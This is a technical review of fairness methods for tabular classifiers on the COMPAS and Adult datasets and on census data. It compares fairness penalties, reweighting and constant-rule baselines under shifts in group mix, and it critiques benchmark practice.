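COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. The dataset of the same name comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which collected the scores and criminal records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with what defendants did over the next two years and found that the scores predicted reoffending correctly 61% of the time. The experiments below train new classifiers on the defendants' records to predict who reoffends within two years, rather than testing the COMPAS scores.

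*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) dates the COMPAS scores to 2013 and 2014. The dataset has 7,214 defendants, or 6,172 after the usual cleaning, and about 45% of those have a positive label. The base rate is about 52% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because ProPublica applied its two-year cut-off only to people who didn't reoffend, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) points out.

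*One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias* (2020) splits a nearly identical version of the file by race and sex. Of its 6,167 defendants, 3,374 are non-white men (55%), 1,620 are white men (26%), 693 are non-white women (11%) and 480 are white women (8%).

Women make up a third of Adult, and non-white defendants make up two thirds of COMPAS. Researchers therefore have to discard records to study a rare group or a target population with a different group mix.

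### Equalised odds with four groups

Maity and colleagues divided the COMPAS defendants into the same four groups, white and non-white men and women. They trained on a random 70% of the data, keeping its natural group mix. From the remaining 30%, they drew a target test set in which the four groups were equal in size and the overall rate of reoffending was unchanged. They repeated this with 100 random splits. The target set was 50% women and 50% white, compared with 19% and 34% in the training data.

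Maity and colleagues trained both models using the reductions method with logistic regression, as in their simulation, but this time for 50 rounds. They set the tolerance for violations of equalised odds at 0.1 for the fair model and 10 for the baseline, which was in effect unconstrained because two rates can't differ by more than 1. For Adult, they used the same set-up but reduced the fair model's tolerance to 0.02.

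| Dataset and test data | Fair model | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, balanced target | 65.2% | 63.4% | +1.8 |
| COMPAS, same mix as training | 66.0% | 66.8% | −0.8 |
| Adult, balanced target | 85.2% | 84.8% | +0.4 |
| Adult, same mix as training | 84.3% | 84.7% | −0.4 |

As the theory predicts, the fair model does better than the standard model on the target and worse on data like the sample. The gap between the two models changes linearly with the share of each population in the test data, so these figures also give a break-even point. The fair model starts to do better about 31% of the way from the training population to the balanced target on COMPAS, and halfway on Adult.

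The COMPAS gain is large compared with the variation between splits, which had a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.3 points for each model. But every split draws on the same 480 white women, who make up a quarter of the target population. If the two models make different predictions for 15% of that population, the limited number of people in the file would give the difference a standard error of about 0.6 points. The gain is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. The gain on Adult is too small to matter much in practice.

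Maity and colleagues did not train a reweighted baseline on either dataset, so we can't tell from their results whether enforcing equalised odds achieved anything that better weights wouldn't have. Giving four groups with the COMPAS proportions equal weight would reduce the effective sample size from 4,300 records to about 2,500, which should still be plenty for a logistic regression with a modest number of features.

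### The target's base rates

The targets in these experiments differ from the training data in more than the group mix. In Adult, about 25% of people are high earners. If half the population were women and nothing else changed, the figure would fall to 21%, and a larger share of non-white people would probably reduce it further. Maity and colleagues kept it at about 25%, which is possible only if high earners make up a larger share of some groups in the target than in the training data.

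In the paper's simulation, every group has the same base rate. If that is also true of the Adult target, about a quarter of the women in it earn more than $50,000, compared with 11% of the women in the survey.

The baseline's accuracy fits this explanation. Ding and colleagues' logistic regression was 85% accurate on Adult's natural mix and did better on women than on men, so it would be 87% accurate on an even mix of women and men with unchanged base rates. Maity and colleagues' baseline was almost as accurate on its natural mix, at 84.7%, but reached only 84.8% on the balanced target. Additional high-earning women in the target would explain the 2-point gap, because classifiers often mistake them for low earners.

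The experiment uses this design because the recovery theorem for equalised odds allows the mix of groups within each label to change, but generally not the overall frequency of positives. A shared base rate also makes it more plausible that the best model for the target satisfies equalised odds. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the theorem on real features. It is weaker evidence about cases where a developer's target population simply contains more women, since those women would still have a base rate of 11%.

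### Demographic parity with two groups

Asiaee and Aryan changed only the group mix. They divided each dataset into two groups, by sex in Adult and by race in COMPAS, and subsampled the groups separately. Women in Adult and Black defendants in COMPAS made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the training data and 50% of the target. Asiaee and Aryan call Black defendants the minority in COMPAS, but this is true only after subsampling.

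The classifier was again a logistic regression. It used five features for Adult (age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours) and two for COMPAS (age and number of prior offences). The fairness term penalized the gap in positive rates, and its strength of 2.0 was chosen to bring that gap close to zero. The table gives average accuracy on the balanced target over 20 random seeds.

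| Dataset | Training share | ERM | Importance weighting | Shrinkage | Importance weighting with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10% | 82.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% | 78.5% |
| Adult | 30% | 82.9% | 83.1% | 83.1% | 78.5% |
| COMPAS | 10% | 65.2% | 66.5% | 66.8% | 61.8% |
| COMPAS | 30% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 66.6% | 62.0% |

In each row, the penalised model makes more mistakes than uncorrected ERM. The difference between shrinkage and ERM roughly measures how much a penalty could recover by correcting the group weights. This difference is at most 0.3 points on Adult and is 1.6 points on COMPAS. The penalty loses between 4 and 5 points on both datasets, which is more than it could recover.

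Correcting the weights first didn't make the penalised models more accurate either. At a training share of 30%, the penalty alone gave 78.8% accuracy on Adult and 62.3% on COMPAS, compared with 78.6% and 62.1% when combined with shrinkage. These differences are within chance variation and don't suggest that a developer who requires parity gains accuracy by correcting the group mix.

The COMPAS results fit the theory of mismatch loss. Raising the training share from 10% to 30% halves its distance from the target share, so the loss should fall to a quarter. ERM trailed importance weighting in accuracy by 1.3 points at the 10% share and 0.4 at 30%, and it trailed shrinkage by 1.6 points and 0.5. These drops are close to the prediction, even though the theory concerns a smooth loss and not accuracy. However, the margins of error are wide enough to fit other curves too. On Adult, the differences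 are too small for this comparison.

Asiaee and Aryan also trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, on Adult with 10% women. Shrinkage reached 84.2%, importance weighting 84.0% and ERM 83.5%. Sex was not among the features, so the model couldn't directly learn separate rules for men and women. These results support reweighting, though the paper gives no standard deviations for them. It also gives no result with a fairness penalty, so this run doesn't test the price of fairness.

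Their trade-off curves for Adult vary the penalty's strength at a training share of 10%. Without reweighting, the curve starts at ERM, with an accuracy of 82.8% and a gap in positive rates of 9.8 points. With shrinkage, it starts at 83.1% and 8.2 points. Accuracy then falls on both curves as the gap narrows. In this setting, neither a weak nor a strong parity penalty beats ERM.

### Labelling everyone a low earner

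On Adult, shrinkage alone scores 83.1% and shrinkage with the penalty scores 78.5%. Asiaee and Aryan describe this difference of 4.6 points as the true price of demographic parity on this data, but a simple check shows that it is too high an estimate.

Consider a rule that labels everyone a low earner. Its gap in positive rates is zero. It is wrong about the 31.2% of men and 11.4% of women who earn more than $50,000, so on an even target its accuracy is

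1 − (0.312 + 0.114)/2 = 78.7%.

This comparison follows from the counts in *Fairness Constraints*, but Asiaee and Aryan don't report it. If they kept the incomplete records, where high earners are less common, the rule would score about 79.3%.

The rule needs no training data and does slightly better than the model with shrinkage and the penalty. The price of fairness relative to the shrinkage model is therefore at most 83.1 − 78.7 = 4.4 points, or about 3.8 points on the full file. The actual value may be much lower, because the best fair model could still pick out some high earners. For instance, it could label people positive only when the evidence is very strong, and set the cut-offs so that men and women receive positive labels equally often.

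The similarity between the two accuracies is troubling. With importance weighting and the penalty, the gap in positive rates was 0.000 at a training share of 10%. A model that never predicts a high income would also have a gap of zero, and its accuracy would be about 78.7%. The penalty may therefore have been so strong that the model stopped identifying high earners. Reporting the share of people it labelled positive would show whether this happened.

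The constant rule also sets a minimum standard for the rest of the trade-off curve. Suppose a developer uses the shrinkage model for a random half of the people and labels the other half low earners. The gap falls from 8.2 points to 4.1, and the accuracy is 80.9%, halfway between the shrinkage model's 83.1% and the constant rule's 78.7%. A penalised model with a gap of 4.1 points is useful only if its accuracy is above 80.9%.

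The penalised models also pass this check on COMPAS. The two groups have reoffending rates of about 52% and 39%, so predicting that nobody reoffends is right for only about 54% of a target population split evenly between them. The penalised models are right for about 62%, so they have clearly learned something. They lose 4 to 5 points of accuracy, which is still only an upper estimate of the price of fairness.

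### The run in which the penalty won

Asiaee and Aryan report only one case where the fairness penalty beat ERM, a run on Adult with 1,000 training records, 5% of them women. ERM scored 74.8% on the even target, the penalised model 76.2% and shrinkage 77.5%.

All three models are less accurate than labelling everyone a low earner, which scores 78.7%. Compared with that rule, each correct high-income label adds one right answer and each incorrect one removes one. A model therefore scores below 78.7% only if most of the people it labels high earners are low earners. For ERM, incorrect high-income labels must outnumber correct ones by 39 in every 1,000 people.

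This would be surprising behaviour for a logistic regression trained on 950 men and 50 women, and Asiaee and Aryan's stress test contradicts it. That test also uses Adult and an even target, but only 1% of its training records are women.

| Training records | Women among them | ERM | Importance weighting | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 81.5% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| 500 | 5 | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
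| 1,000 | 10 | 82.3% | 81.8% | 82.4% |

With 1,000 records, ERM scores 82.3% when there are 10 women and 7.5 points lower when there are 50, even though the second mix is closer to the target. ERM's standard deviations in the stress test were about half a point at this size, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap. Asiaee and Aryan describe no difference in features, model or target that would account for it. One of the two experiments must contain an error or differ from its description. The reversal is more likely to be the faulty one because its results fall below the constant rule.

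The reversal also implies a different price of fairness. After correction, the penalised model trails shrinkage by 1.3 points, which Asiaee and Aryan call the true cost of fairness, but their main experiment gave 4.6 points. Both experiments use the same dataset, criterion and target mix, and the price of fairness doesn't depend on the training share or the number of records. So at most one figure can be right, unless the models reached very different levels of parity.

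Even if the accuracies are correct, something other than a change in group weights could explain the penalised model's higher accuracy. When most of a model's high-income labels are wrong, assigning fewer of them can raise its accuracy. A parity penalty that pushes the model towards labelling everyone a low earner would do this, and could raise accuracy from 74.8% towards 78.7% without giving women more weight. According to the earlier calculation of record weights, a parity penalty on Adult lowers women's total weight.

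The stress test suggests there is little accuracy to recover on Adult. Training almost entirely on men still gives 82.3%, less than a point below the 83.1% that shrinkage achieved with 10% women. If strict parity lowers accuracy by anywhere near 4 points, the penalty can't beat ERM on this target.

The stress test is more useful as evidence about reweighting. With 500 records, importance weighting gives each of the five women as much weight as 99 men, which leaves the equivalent of about 20 equally weighted records. The standard deviation of its accuracy across seeds was 2.2 points, compared with 0.6 for ERM and 0.5 for shrinkage. Its log loss was also the highest, at 0.427, compared with 0.409 for ERM and 0.407 for shrinkage.

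Shrinkage avoids the harm that full reweighting can do to a very small group, but it barely improves on ERM. It was 0.1 or 0.2 points more accurate than ERM with 500 or 1,000 records, and 0.1 points less accurate with 200. The method for choosing the weight hardly works in the smallest sample. Asiaee and Aryan used three-fold cross-validation, and that sample has only two women, so at least one fold has no women to measure the loss on.

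### Why the results differ

Differences in baseline don't explain why the fair models of Maity and colleagues outperformed standard training under equalised odds while those of Asiaee and Aryan did worse under demographic parity. A reweighted baseline could have reduced or reversed the lead of Maity and colleagues' models, but Asiaee and Aryan's penalised models did worse than even uncorrected ERM in the main experiments.

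The fairness criterion is a better explanation. An accurate classifier can come close to satisfying equalised odds even when base rates differ, and the COMPAS experiment also used a fairly loose tolerance of 0.1. Demographic parity, when enforced almost exactly, requires a classifier to make positive predictions at almost the same rate for each group, even though base rates differ by 20 percentage points between men and women in Adult and by about 13 points between Black and white defendants in COMPAS.

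The targets also differ, and on COMPAS the two shifts move the racial mix in opposite directions. Maity and colleagues train on data that are two thirds non-white and test on a target that is half non-white, while Asiaee and Aryan train on data with 10% to 30% Black defendants and test on a target with 50%. Maity and colleagues' target also has far more women than their training data and keeps the overall frequency of reoffending fixed, which removes some of the conflict between accuracy and equalised odds.

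The effects are compatible in size despite their opposite signs. Correcting the group weights gained 1.6 points on COMPAS in the experiment with 10% Black defendants, and equalised odds gained 1.8 points on its own target. Both gains suggest that ERM loses a point or two on COMPAS when trained on the wrong mix. A criterion that barely reduces performance can recover some of that loss, but one that reduces it by 4 points can't. Running both criteria on both targets with the same features would test this explanation, but neither paper does so.

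### Varying the mix continuously

In September 2026, Taturyan and colleagues published experiments on the same two datasets in which the group mix varies over a wide range. They simulate each mix by weighting records instead of discarding them. Their own method, STABLE, trains 30 logistic regressions, each weighted for a different mix, and averages their predictions. For demographic parity, it sets the averaging weights to keep the overall rate of positive predictions close to a fixed level at every mix. For equal opportunity, it does the same with the true positive rate.

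The prediction rate of unconstrained ERM changed greatly with the group mix. Established fairness methods, including the reductions method, sometimes kept the rate nearly constant but often left it far from the intended level. STABLE kept it closest to that level on both datasets. On COMPAS, STABLE was also more accurate than its two main competitors at a given level of fairness. On Adult, all methods were within half a point of each other in accuracy under equal opportunity, but STABLE lost more accuracy than the others under strict demographic parity.

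One result supports the check against constant rules. The candidates that STABLE can average include two constant predictors, one for each label. When Taturyan and colleagues replaced their objective with one based on robust optimisation, the fairest model for COMPAS under demographic parity was a constant predictor whose value varied between seeds.

They also trained on census records from California and tested on 11 other states, each with its own racial mix. The reductions method and a post-processing method gave fewer positive predictions than intended in states with a high proportion of white residents. STABLE stayed closest to the intended rate, but its rate still varied somewhat between states, as we would expect when states differ in more than their group proportions.

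These comparisons measure how stable predictions are and how accurate the fair methods are relative to one another. They don't show whether a fair model makes fewer mistakes than unconstrained ERM once the group mix has changed. One could test this with the same design by also recording the error rates of ERM, a reweighted model and the constant rules at each mix.

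## How far benchmark trade-off curves can be trusted

Researchers usually compare fairness methods by plotting accuracy against a fairness gap. They train each method many times, varying the penalty's strength, measure each model's accuracy and gap on test data, and plot one point per model. They then drop every model that another model beats on both measures. The remaining points form the Pareto frontier, and the line through them is the method's trade-off curve.

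The three models from the 900/100 example give a small curve of this kind.

| Model | Gap in group risks | Accuracy on the 900/100 mix | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 points | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| C | 15 points | 85.5% | 79.5% |
| B | 6 points | 85.4% | 83.0% |

On the training mix, a smaller gap always comes with lower accuracy, so all three models are on the frontier. On the even mix, B has both the smallest gap and the highest accuracy, so it is the only model on the frontier and there is no trade-off. A researcher who tests on a held-out part of the training file sees only the training-mix curve.

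The curve also depends on whether the researcher allows random choices between models. Choosing randomly between A and B beats C on the training mix, as it did under the reductions method, so allowing it would remove C from the frontier.

### Base model, tuning, cut-off and chance

A fairness method is usually added to an ordinary learning algorithm, and the choice of algorithm can matter more than the choice of fairness method. On a census task about commuting times, Ding and colleagues got 57.4% accuracy from logistic regression and 65.0% from gradient-boosted decision trees. A fairness method built on boosted trees could lose 7 points of accuracy on this task and still beat an unconstrained logistic regression.

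Tuning has a similar effect. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained each of 20 methods 50 times on every dataset, with randomly chosen settings each time. Some fairness methods built on boosted trees had higher test accuracy than the unconstrained trees, possibly because they used more computing time. The reductions method had the same number of trials as the trees alone but took about ten times as long to fit.

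The number of trials also matters if the researcher picks the frontier from test results. Suppose 50 models are equally good and their measured accuracies have independent errors of 0.5 points. The best will look about 1.1 points better than the average. Models tested on the same records share part of their error, so the real effect is smaller, but it still favours the method with more trials. Choosing models on separate validation data avoids the problem.

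The decision cut-off can move a model a long way across the plot. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports results for ERM on Adult at two cut-offs, in an experiment that artificially changed the base rates of the training data. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, accuracy was 84% and the gap in positive rates was 24 points. At about 0.22, the cut-off that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, accuracy was 78% and the gap was 40 points. A second gap, based on error rates, instead fell from 39 points to 28. A comparison between methods that use different cut-offs may therefore reflect the cut-offs and not the training.

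Chance affects measured fairness even more than measured accuracy. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 records from a dataset, retraining a classifier and recomputing its fairness gaps each time. They also kept one classifier fixed and redrew only the records used to measure its gaps. The gaps varied widely in both experiments.

A random sample of 1,000 Adult records contains only about 37 high-earning women, so it gives an imprecise estimate of the equal opportunity gap. If the true positive rates are 55% for women and 61% for men, as in the random forest of Chen and colleagues, the measured gap has a standard error of roughly 9 points, and a true gap of 6 points could easily appear as zero or 15. The demographic parity gap has a standard error of only about 2 points, because it is calculated from all the women, not just the high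 earners. Even the full dataset may not be enough to distinguish good methods. When Taturyan and colleagues compared methods for equal opportunity on Adult, the differences in the fairness gap were within the variation between random seeds.

### The income cut-off in Adult

The Adult dataset separates high earners from low earners at $50,000, which is an arbitrary threshold. In 1994 the median US income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall and the 88th among Black people. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the original survey with actual incomes so that they could vary the threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000. They applied three methods to boosted trees: one that changes the data, the reductions method, and separate decision cut-offs for each group.

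Demographic parity reduced accuracy much more at income cut-offs near $25,000 than near $50,000. Giving everyone the same label satisfies parity, so parity never requires losing more accuracy than that rule would lose. This limit helps explain the difference. At $50,000, about a quarter of people are above the cut-off and the boosted trees mislabel 13.6%, so labelling everyone a low earner loses only about 11 points. With a cut-off near the median, the same rule would mislabel about half the people. The small accuracy loss from parity on Adult is therefore partly a result of its creators' choice of a $50,000 cut-off.

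The choice of income cut-off also changed how the criteria relate to each other. When the reductions method enforced demographic parity, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the cut-off rose. A curve for one criterion can therefore improve while the other gets worse.

Ding and colleagues built five replacement prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey. The table gives accuracy on the 2018 data for the whole country.

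| Task: does the person... | Records | Best constant rule | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| earn more than $50,000? | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| have public health insurance? | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| live at the same address as a year ago? | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| have a job? | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
| commute for more than 20 minutes? | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

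Every trade-off plot for these tasks should include the constant rule, which makes the same prediction for everyone and so satisfies demographic parity. On the address task, logistic regression is only 0.1 points more accurate than this rule, and boosted trees are 2.1 points more accurate. Requiring demographic parity there can't lower the boosted trees' accuracy by more than about 2 points, so a nearly flat curve would not be evidence that the fairness method works well.

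Results on the new tasks also vary by state. Setting a separate cut-off for each group to achieve demographic parity lowered accuracy on the income task by less than 1 percentage point in some states and by almost 5 in others. A single national figure for the accuracy loss would hide this variation.

Later researchers have adopted the new tasks but still use the old dataset. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) combines the five tasks with three protected attributes and eight states to make 120 tests, and adds 12 more from other sources. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) still describes Adult, COMPAS and a set of German credit records as arguably the field's de facto benchmark. The German data are no better for measuring small differences, since they contain only 1,000 records from the 1970s. Asiaee and Aryan used Adult and COMPAS in 2026, so the criticism of Adult's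 income cut-off also applies to their results on the price of fairness.

### What the COMPAS labels record

The first problem with COMPAS is that its labels record whether the police arrested someone again, not whether the person committed another offence, as *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, so the error in the labels is probably related to race. If white people who reoffend are less likely to be caught, more of them will be wrongly labelled as not reoffending. Blum and Stangl analyse this kind of label bias, but nobody knows how large it is in COMPAS, because no dataset records all offences.

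The other columns have faults as well:

- **Race.** In criminal justice data that Bao and colleagues cite, officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they designated as Black. COMPAS also treats Hispanic as a race.
- **Features.** The number of past arrests reflects earlier policing as well as earlier behaviour.
- **Selection.** Researchers can observe a new arrest only if a judge released the defendant, so the sample depends on past decisions about bail and detention.

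The error in ProPublica's two-year cut-off is easier to measure. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found that the file wrongly includes 998 reoffenders, which makes the total number of reoffenders about 40% too high. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, but hardly changes the accuracy, false positive rate or false negative rate of the COMPAS scores.

The correction matters a great deal for trade-off curves because it raises the accuracy of the constant rule, which predicts that nobody reoffends, from 54.9% to 63.8%. The two models of Maity and colleagues were 66% to 67% accurate on COMPAS's natural mix. If new models kept that accuracy on the corrected file, they would beat the constant rule by only 2 or 3 points. Enforcing equalised odds could then lower accuracy by no more than that, because the constant rule already satisfies equalised odds.

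Researchers have largely accepted this critique but keep using the data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* repeats the advice not to demonstrate new methods on COMPAS, and Cruz and Hardt left it out for this reason. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges the concerns and presents its COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with an earlier method. The COMPAS results in the previous section seem best read the same way. Equalised odds improved the prediction of recorded arrests on a balanced target, which is some evidence for the theory but doesn't show that the model predicted reoffending any better.

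### Comparing methods at equal fairness

Cruz and Hardt examined two common faults in comparisons of fairness methods. Many papers compare models that meet a criterion to different degrees, or methods built on different base models. Suppose a fairness method reaches 78% accuracy with a gap of 5 points, while an ordinary logistic regression reaches 77% with a gap of 20. The fairness method's extra point of accuracy may come from something unrelated to the criterion, such as longer training that improved its risk scores, and meeting the criterion may still have lowered its accuracy.

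The remedy, unprocessing, separates these two effects. It keeps the fair model's scores but chooses a new decision cut-off for each group to maximize accuracy, with no fairness requirement. If this raises the fair model's accuracy to 80%, its scores allow accuracy 3 points higher than the logistic regression's, and the fairness criterion had lowered its accuracy by 2 points.

The opposite step, postprocessing, chooses the group cut-offs that give the highest accuracy for a given limit on the gap. Earlier comparisons usually set that limit to zero for postprocessing but allowed competing methods some gap. Cruz and Hardt showed how to find the best cut-offs for any limit on equalised odds by solving a linear program, which let them compare postprocessing with other methods at the same level of fairness.

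They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, including the five census tasks. On each dataset, they used validation data to pick the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness. They then postprocessed that model to meet each fairness limit, in steps of 0.01. On test data, its curve matched or beat all the other models at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals.

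Theory predicts this result when the scores are close to the true probabilities, because the best fair classifier then differs from the best unconstrained one only in its cut-offs. Ding and colleagues had conjectured that no method would beat separate cut-offs for each group on their census tasks, whether the goal was demographic parity or equal error rates. Cruz and Hardt confirmed this for equal error rates but did not test demographic parity.

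Fairness training can still be useful despite their finding. On three of the five census tasks, the model with the best scores had come from a fairness method. They also studied only tabular data, not images or text, and postprocessing needs each person's group at the time of the decision, which the methods that Taturyan and colleagues compared in 2026 don't use. Taturyan and colleagues' own method beat a postprocessing method on COMPAS, but that doesn't contradict the earlier result, because neither method could set separate cut-offs for each group.

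Cruz and Hardt used random splits, so their training and test data had the same group mix. Unprocessing is still useful when the mix changes. The best cut-off for a group minimises that group's errors, so it doesn't depend on the group's share of the target population. A developer who is allowed to use group membership can take ERM's scores, tune one cut-off per group and recover part of the mismatch loss without adding a fairness penalty or knowing the target's group mix. This works only if the scores rank people in the smaller group well and the group has enough records for tuning.

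### Fairness on the training file and on new records

A penalty reduces the gap on the training records, but the gap on new records may be larger. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured this difference for neural networks trained on COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute. They compared ERM with three fairness penalties at several sample sizes. All four methods had a larger gap on test data than on training data, especially with few records. Some penalties increased the difference, in certain cases to twice that of ERM.

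For demographic parity, their upper bound on this difference is proportional to

1/(n0 + 2) + 1/(n1 + 2),

multiplied by a factor that grows with how much the model depends on individual records. For the 900/100 file the sum is 0.0109, compared with 0.0040 for 500 records from each group. For equalised odds the bound depends on the smallest combination of group and label, which in that file is the 20 positives in group 1. A penalty is therefore least reliable for rare groups, which are also the reason for using one when the target contains more of them.

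Based on this result, Laakom and colleagues tried making each training batch half male and half female. The table gives the demographic parity gap on test data for three penalties.

| Penalty | 250 records | 250, balanced batches | 2,500 records | 2,500, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 5.6 points | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| HSIC | 10.1 points | 5.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover | 12.8 points | 10.6 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

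Women make up about a fifth of COMPAS, so balanced batches raise their weight to one half, as importance weighting for an even target would. Correcting the group mix may therefore also help a penalty keep its effect on new data. However, these results don't include accuracy, and a model that gives everyone nearly the same prediction would also have a small gap.

Measured gaps are also biased upward, because researchers take the absolute value of the difference between groups. If the standard error is 3 points, a perfectly fair model will have an average measured gap of 2.4 points. Some of the unfairness measured on small test sets is therefore noise.

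Differences in accuracy are often just as uncertain. A test set with 30% of the COMPAS defendants has about 1,850 people. If two models disagree on 10% of them, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Detecting a half-point difference with reasonable confidence would take about 16,000 test records, more than twice the number in the whole file.

Repeating the split 100 times doesn't solve this, because every split draws on the same people. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) compares methods with paired t-tests over 100 runs. Pairing is appropriate because every method gets the same training and test data in each run. But the t-test assumes the runs are independent, and if they reuse the same records, the test will overstate the evidence for a difference between methods.

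### Census data across states and years

When researchers create a shift by subsampling groups, a fixed model's risk in each group and its fairness gaps stay the same, apart from sampling noise. Natural shifts can change both. If a model's fairness gap differs a lot between two states, the states must differ in more than their group mix.

Ding and colleagues found such changes between US states when they trained boosted trees for the income task on one state and tested them on the other 49. Accuracy and the parity gap could rise or fall, and a model that satisfied demographic parity in the training state might violate it in another. Changes over time were smaller. When they trained on 2014 data and tested on each year up to 2018, accuracy fell slightly and the parity gap stayed almost the same, with or without a fairness method.

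In *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023) come closer to testing whether a penalty beats standard training. They compared a neural network trained with and without a demographic parity penalty based on sex. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Task and shift | Plain network: accuracy | Plain network: gap | With penalty: accuracy | With penalty: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
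| Income, 2016 to 2018 | 77.75% | 3.3 points | 77.74% | 2.1 points |
| Income, Michigan to California | 75.62% | 5.2 points | 75.52% | 2.9 points |
| Employment, 2016 to 2018 | 80.46% | 1.1 points | 80.37% | 0.8 points |
| Employment, Michigan to California | 79.02% | 0.7 points | 75.34% | 0.4 points |

The penalty kept much of its effect on the gap, and in three of the four cases accuracy was about the same as with standard training. In the fourth, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3.7 points while reducing a gap that was already below 1 point. It did not improve accuracy in any of the four. In nine further tests with artificial shifts in the features, it was more accurate than standard training in three, by at most 0.3 points.

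The share of women is probably similar in Michigan and California, so there was little mismatch loss for a penalty to recover in these tests. The results are good evidence about whether parity carries over to new places, but weak evidence about underrepresented groups.

The same applies to the 2026 study with paired t-tests, *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures*. It trained classifiers on California data to predict public health insurance and tested them in eight states, again with sex as the attribute. Three established fairness methods scored very close to a plain support vector machine on both performance and fairness in every state. The study also proposes a new method, which was the fairest in all eight states by a measure based on equal opportunity. The new method had the best F1 score in five states but did poorly in Florida,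 Georgia and Texas, where far fewer people have public insurance. Coverage in the raw data is nearly equal across groups, so there was little unfairness to remove.

Race is a better test because the racial mix varies between states. In the 11-state experiment by Taturyan and colleagues, two established methods drifted from the intended rate of positive predictions despite a tight fairness budget of 0.01.

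### Medical models in new hospitals

Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping, so moving a model from one to another changes much more than the group mix. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using methods that included ERM, resampling by group and group DRO. The models covered four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients by age, race and sex. The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other sites in the US, Spain and Vietnam.

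In Boston, ERM's false negative rate for an enlarged heart differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Two fairness methods, Group DRO and one that removes group information from the network, closed this gap and ranked sick patients above healthy ones about as well as ERM overall.

Models that ranked patients well in Boston generally did so elsewhere, but the fairest models in Boston often weren't the fairest at other sites. Across 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere ranged from −0.50 to 0.98. It was negative in five and weakly positive in three. Where it was negative, a developer who picked the fairest model on Boston data would tend to get one of the less fair models at the new hospital.

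These moves change much more than the group mix, as the differences in disease rates show. Doctors had diagnosed an enlarged heart in 14.9% of the Boston images, 2.5% of those in a Maryland dataset and 22.6% of those from Hanoi.

Newer studies support the same caution but are less detailed. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) studied models that outline the heart in scans and perform unequally across ethnic groups. Oversampling the smaller group narrowed the gap on data from the original source. On an external dataset, where the ordinary model had no significant gap, oversampling neither narrowed the gap nor improved performance. Cropping the images to the area around the heart improved performance for both groups on the external data. The difference between groups had come mainly from parts of the image outside the heart, so cropping those parts out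 worked better than oversampling.

Most medical developers don't run such tests. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies. Only 27 tested their model on data from another centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points, and only 11 checked fairness across groups of mothers. None had tested a fairness method on new patients after the method was finalized. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* compared intensive-care models across US hospitals and found that racial fairness varied in a different pattern from accuracy, so checking accuracy alone is not enough.

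### A test that could establish a win

No experiment described so far compares a fairness penalty with all the relevant baselines on a target with a different group mix. The census data are large enough for such an experiment. A researcher could draw 50 training files of 10,000 records each from the income task's 1.66 million records, with one group reduced to a tenth, and still have more than a million records for testing. Because the files wouldn't overlap, their results would be much closer to independent than those from 100 splits of COMPAS. If two models disagreed on 10% of 500,000 test records, sampling error in the test set would add less than 0.05 points to the uncertainty about the difference between them.

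The researcher should train each method on the same 50 files and analyse the difference between methods within each file. The main result would be the error rate weighted to the target mix, reported alongside the two group risks, R0 and R1, so that readers can calculate the error rate for any other mix.

A lead over ERM alone would settle whether the penalty helps, but not why. Other baselines would test particular explanations.

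| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting and shrinkage weighting | The penalty only corrected the group mix |
| ERM's scores with a separate cut-off for each group | The penalty only moved the cut-offs |
| ERM with the same computing time as the penalty | The fair model only had a longer search |
| Both constant rules | All the trained models were poor |
| Group DRO | Another method without a target share would do as well |

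All methods should have the same number of trials and the same computing time, and the researcher should choose each method's settings by target-weighted validation error. The validation records must come out of each 10,000-record file, because a developer with few records from one group would not have a large balanced validation set. Using one would hide the noise that makes tuning difficult in practice.

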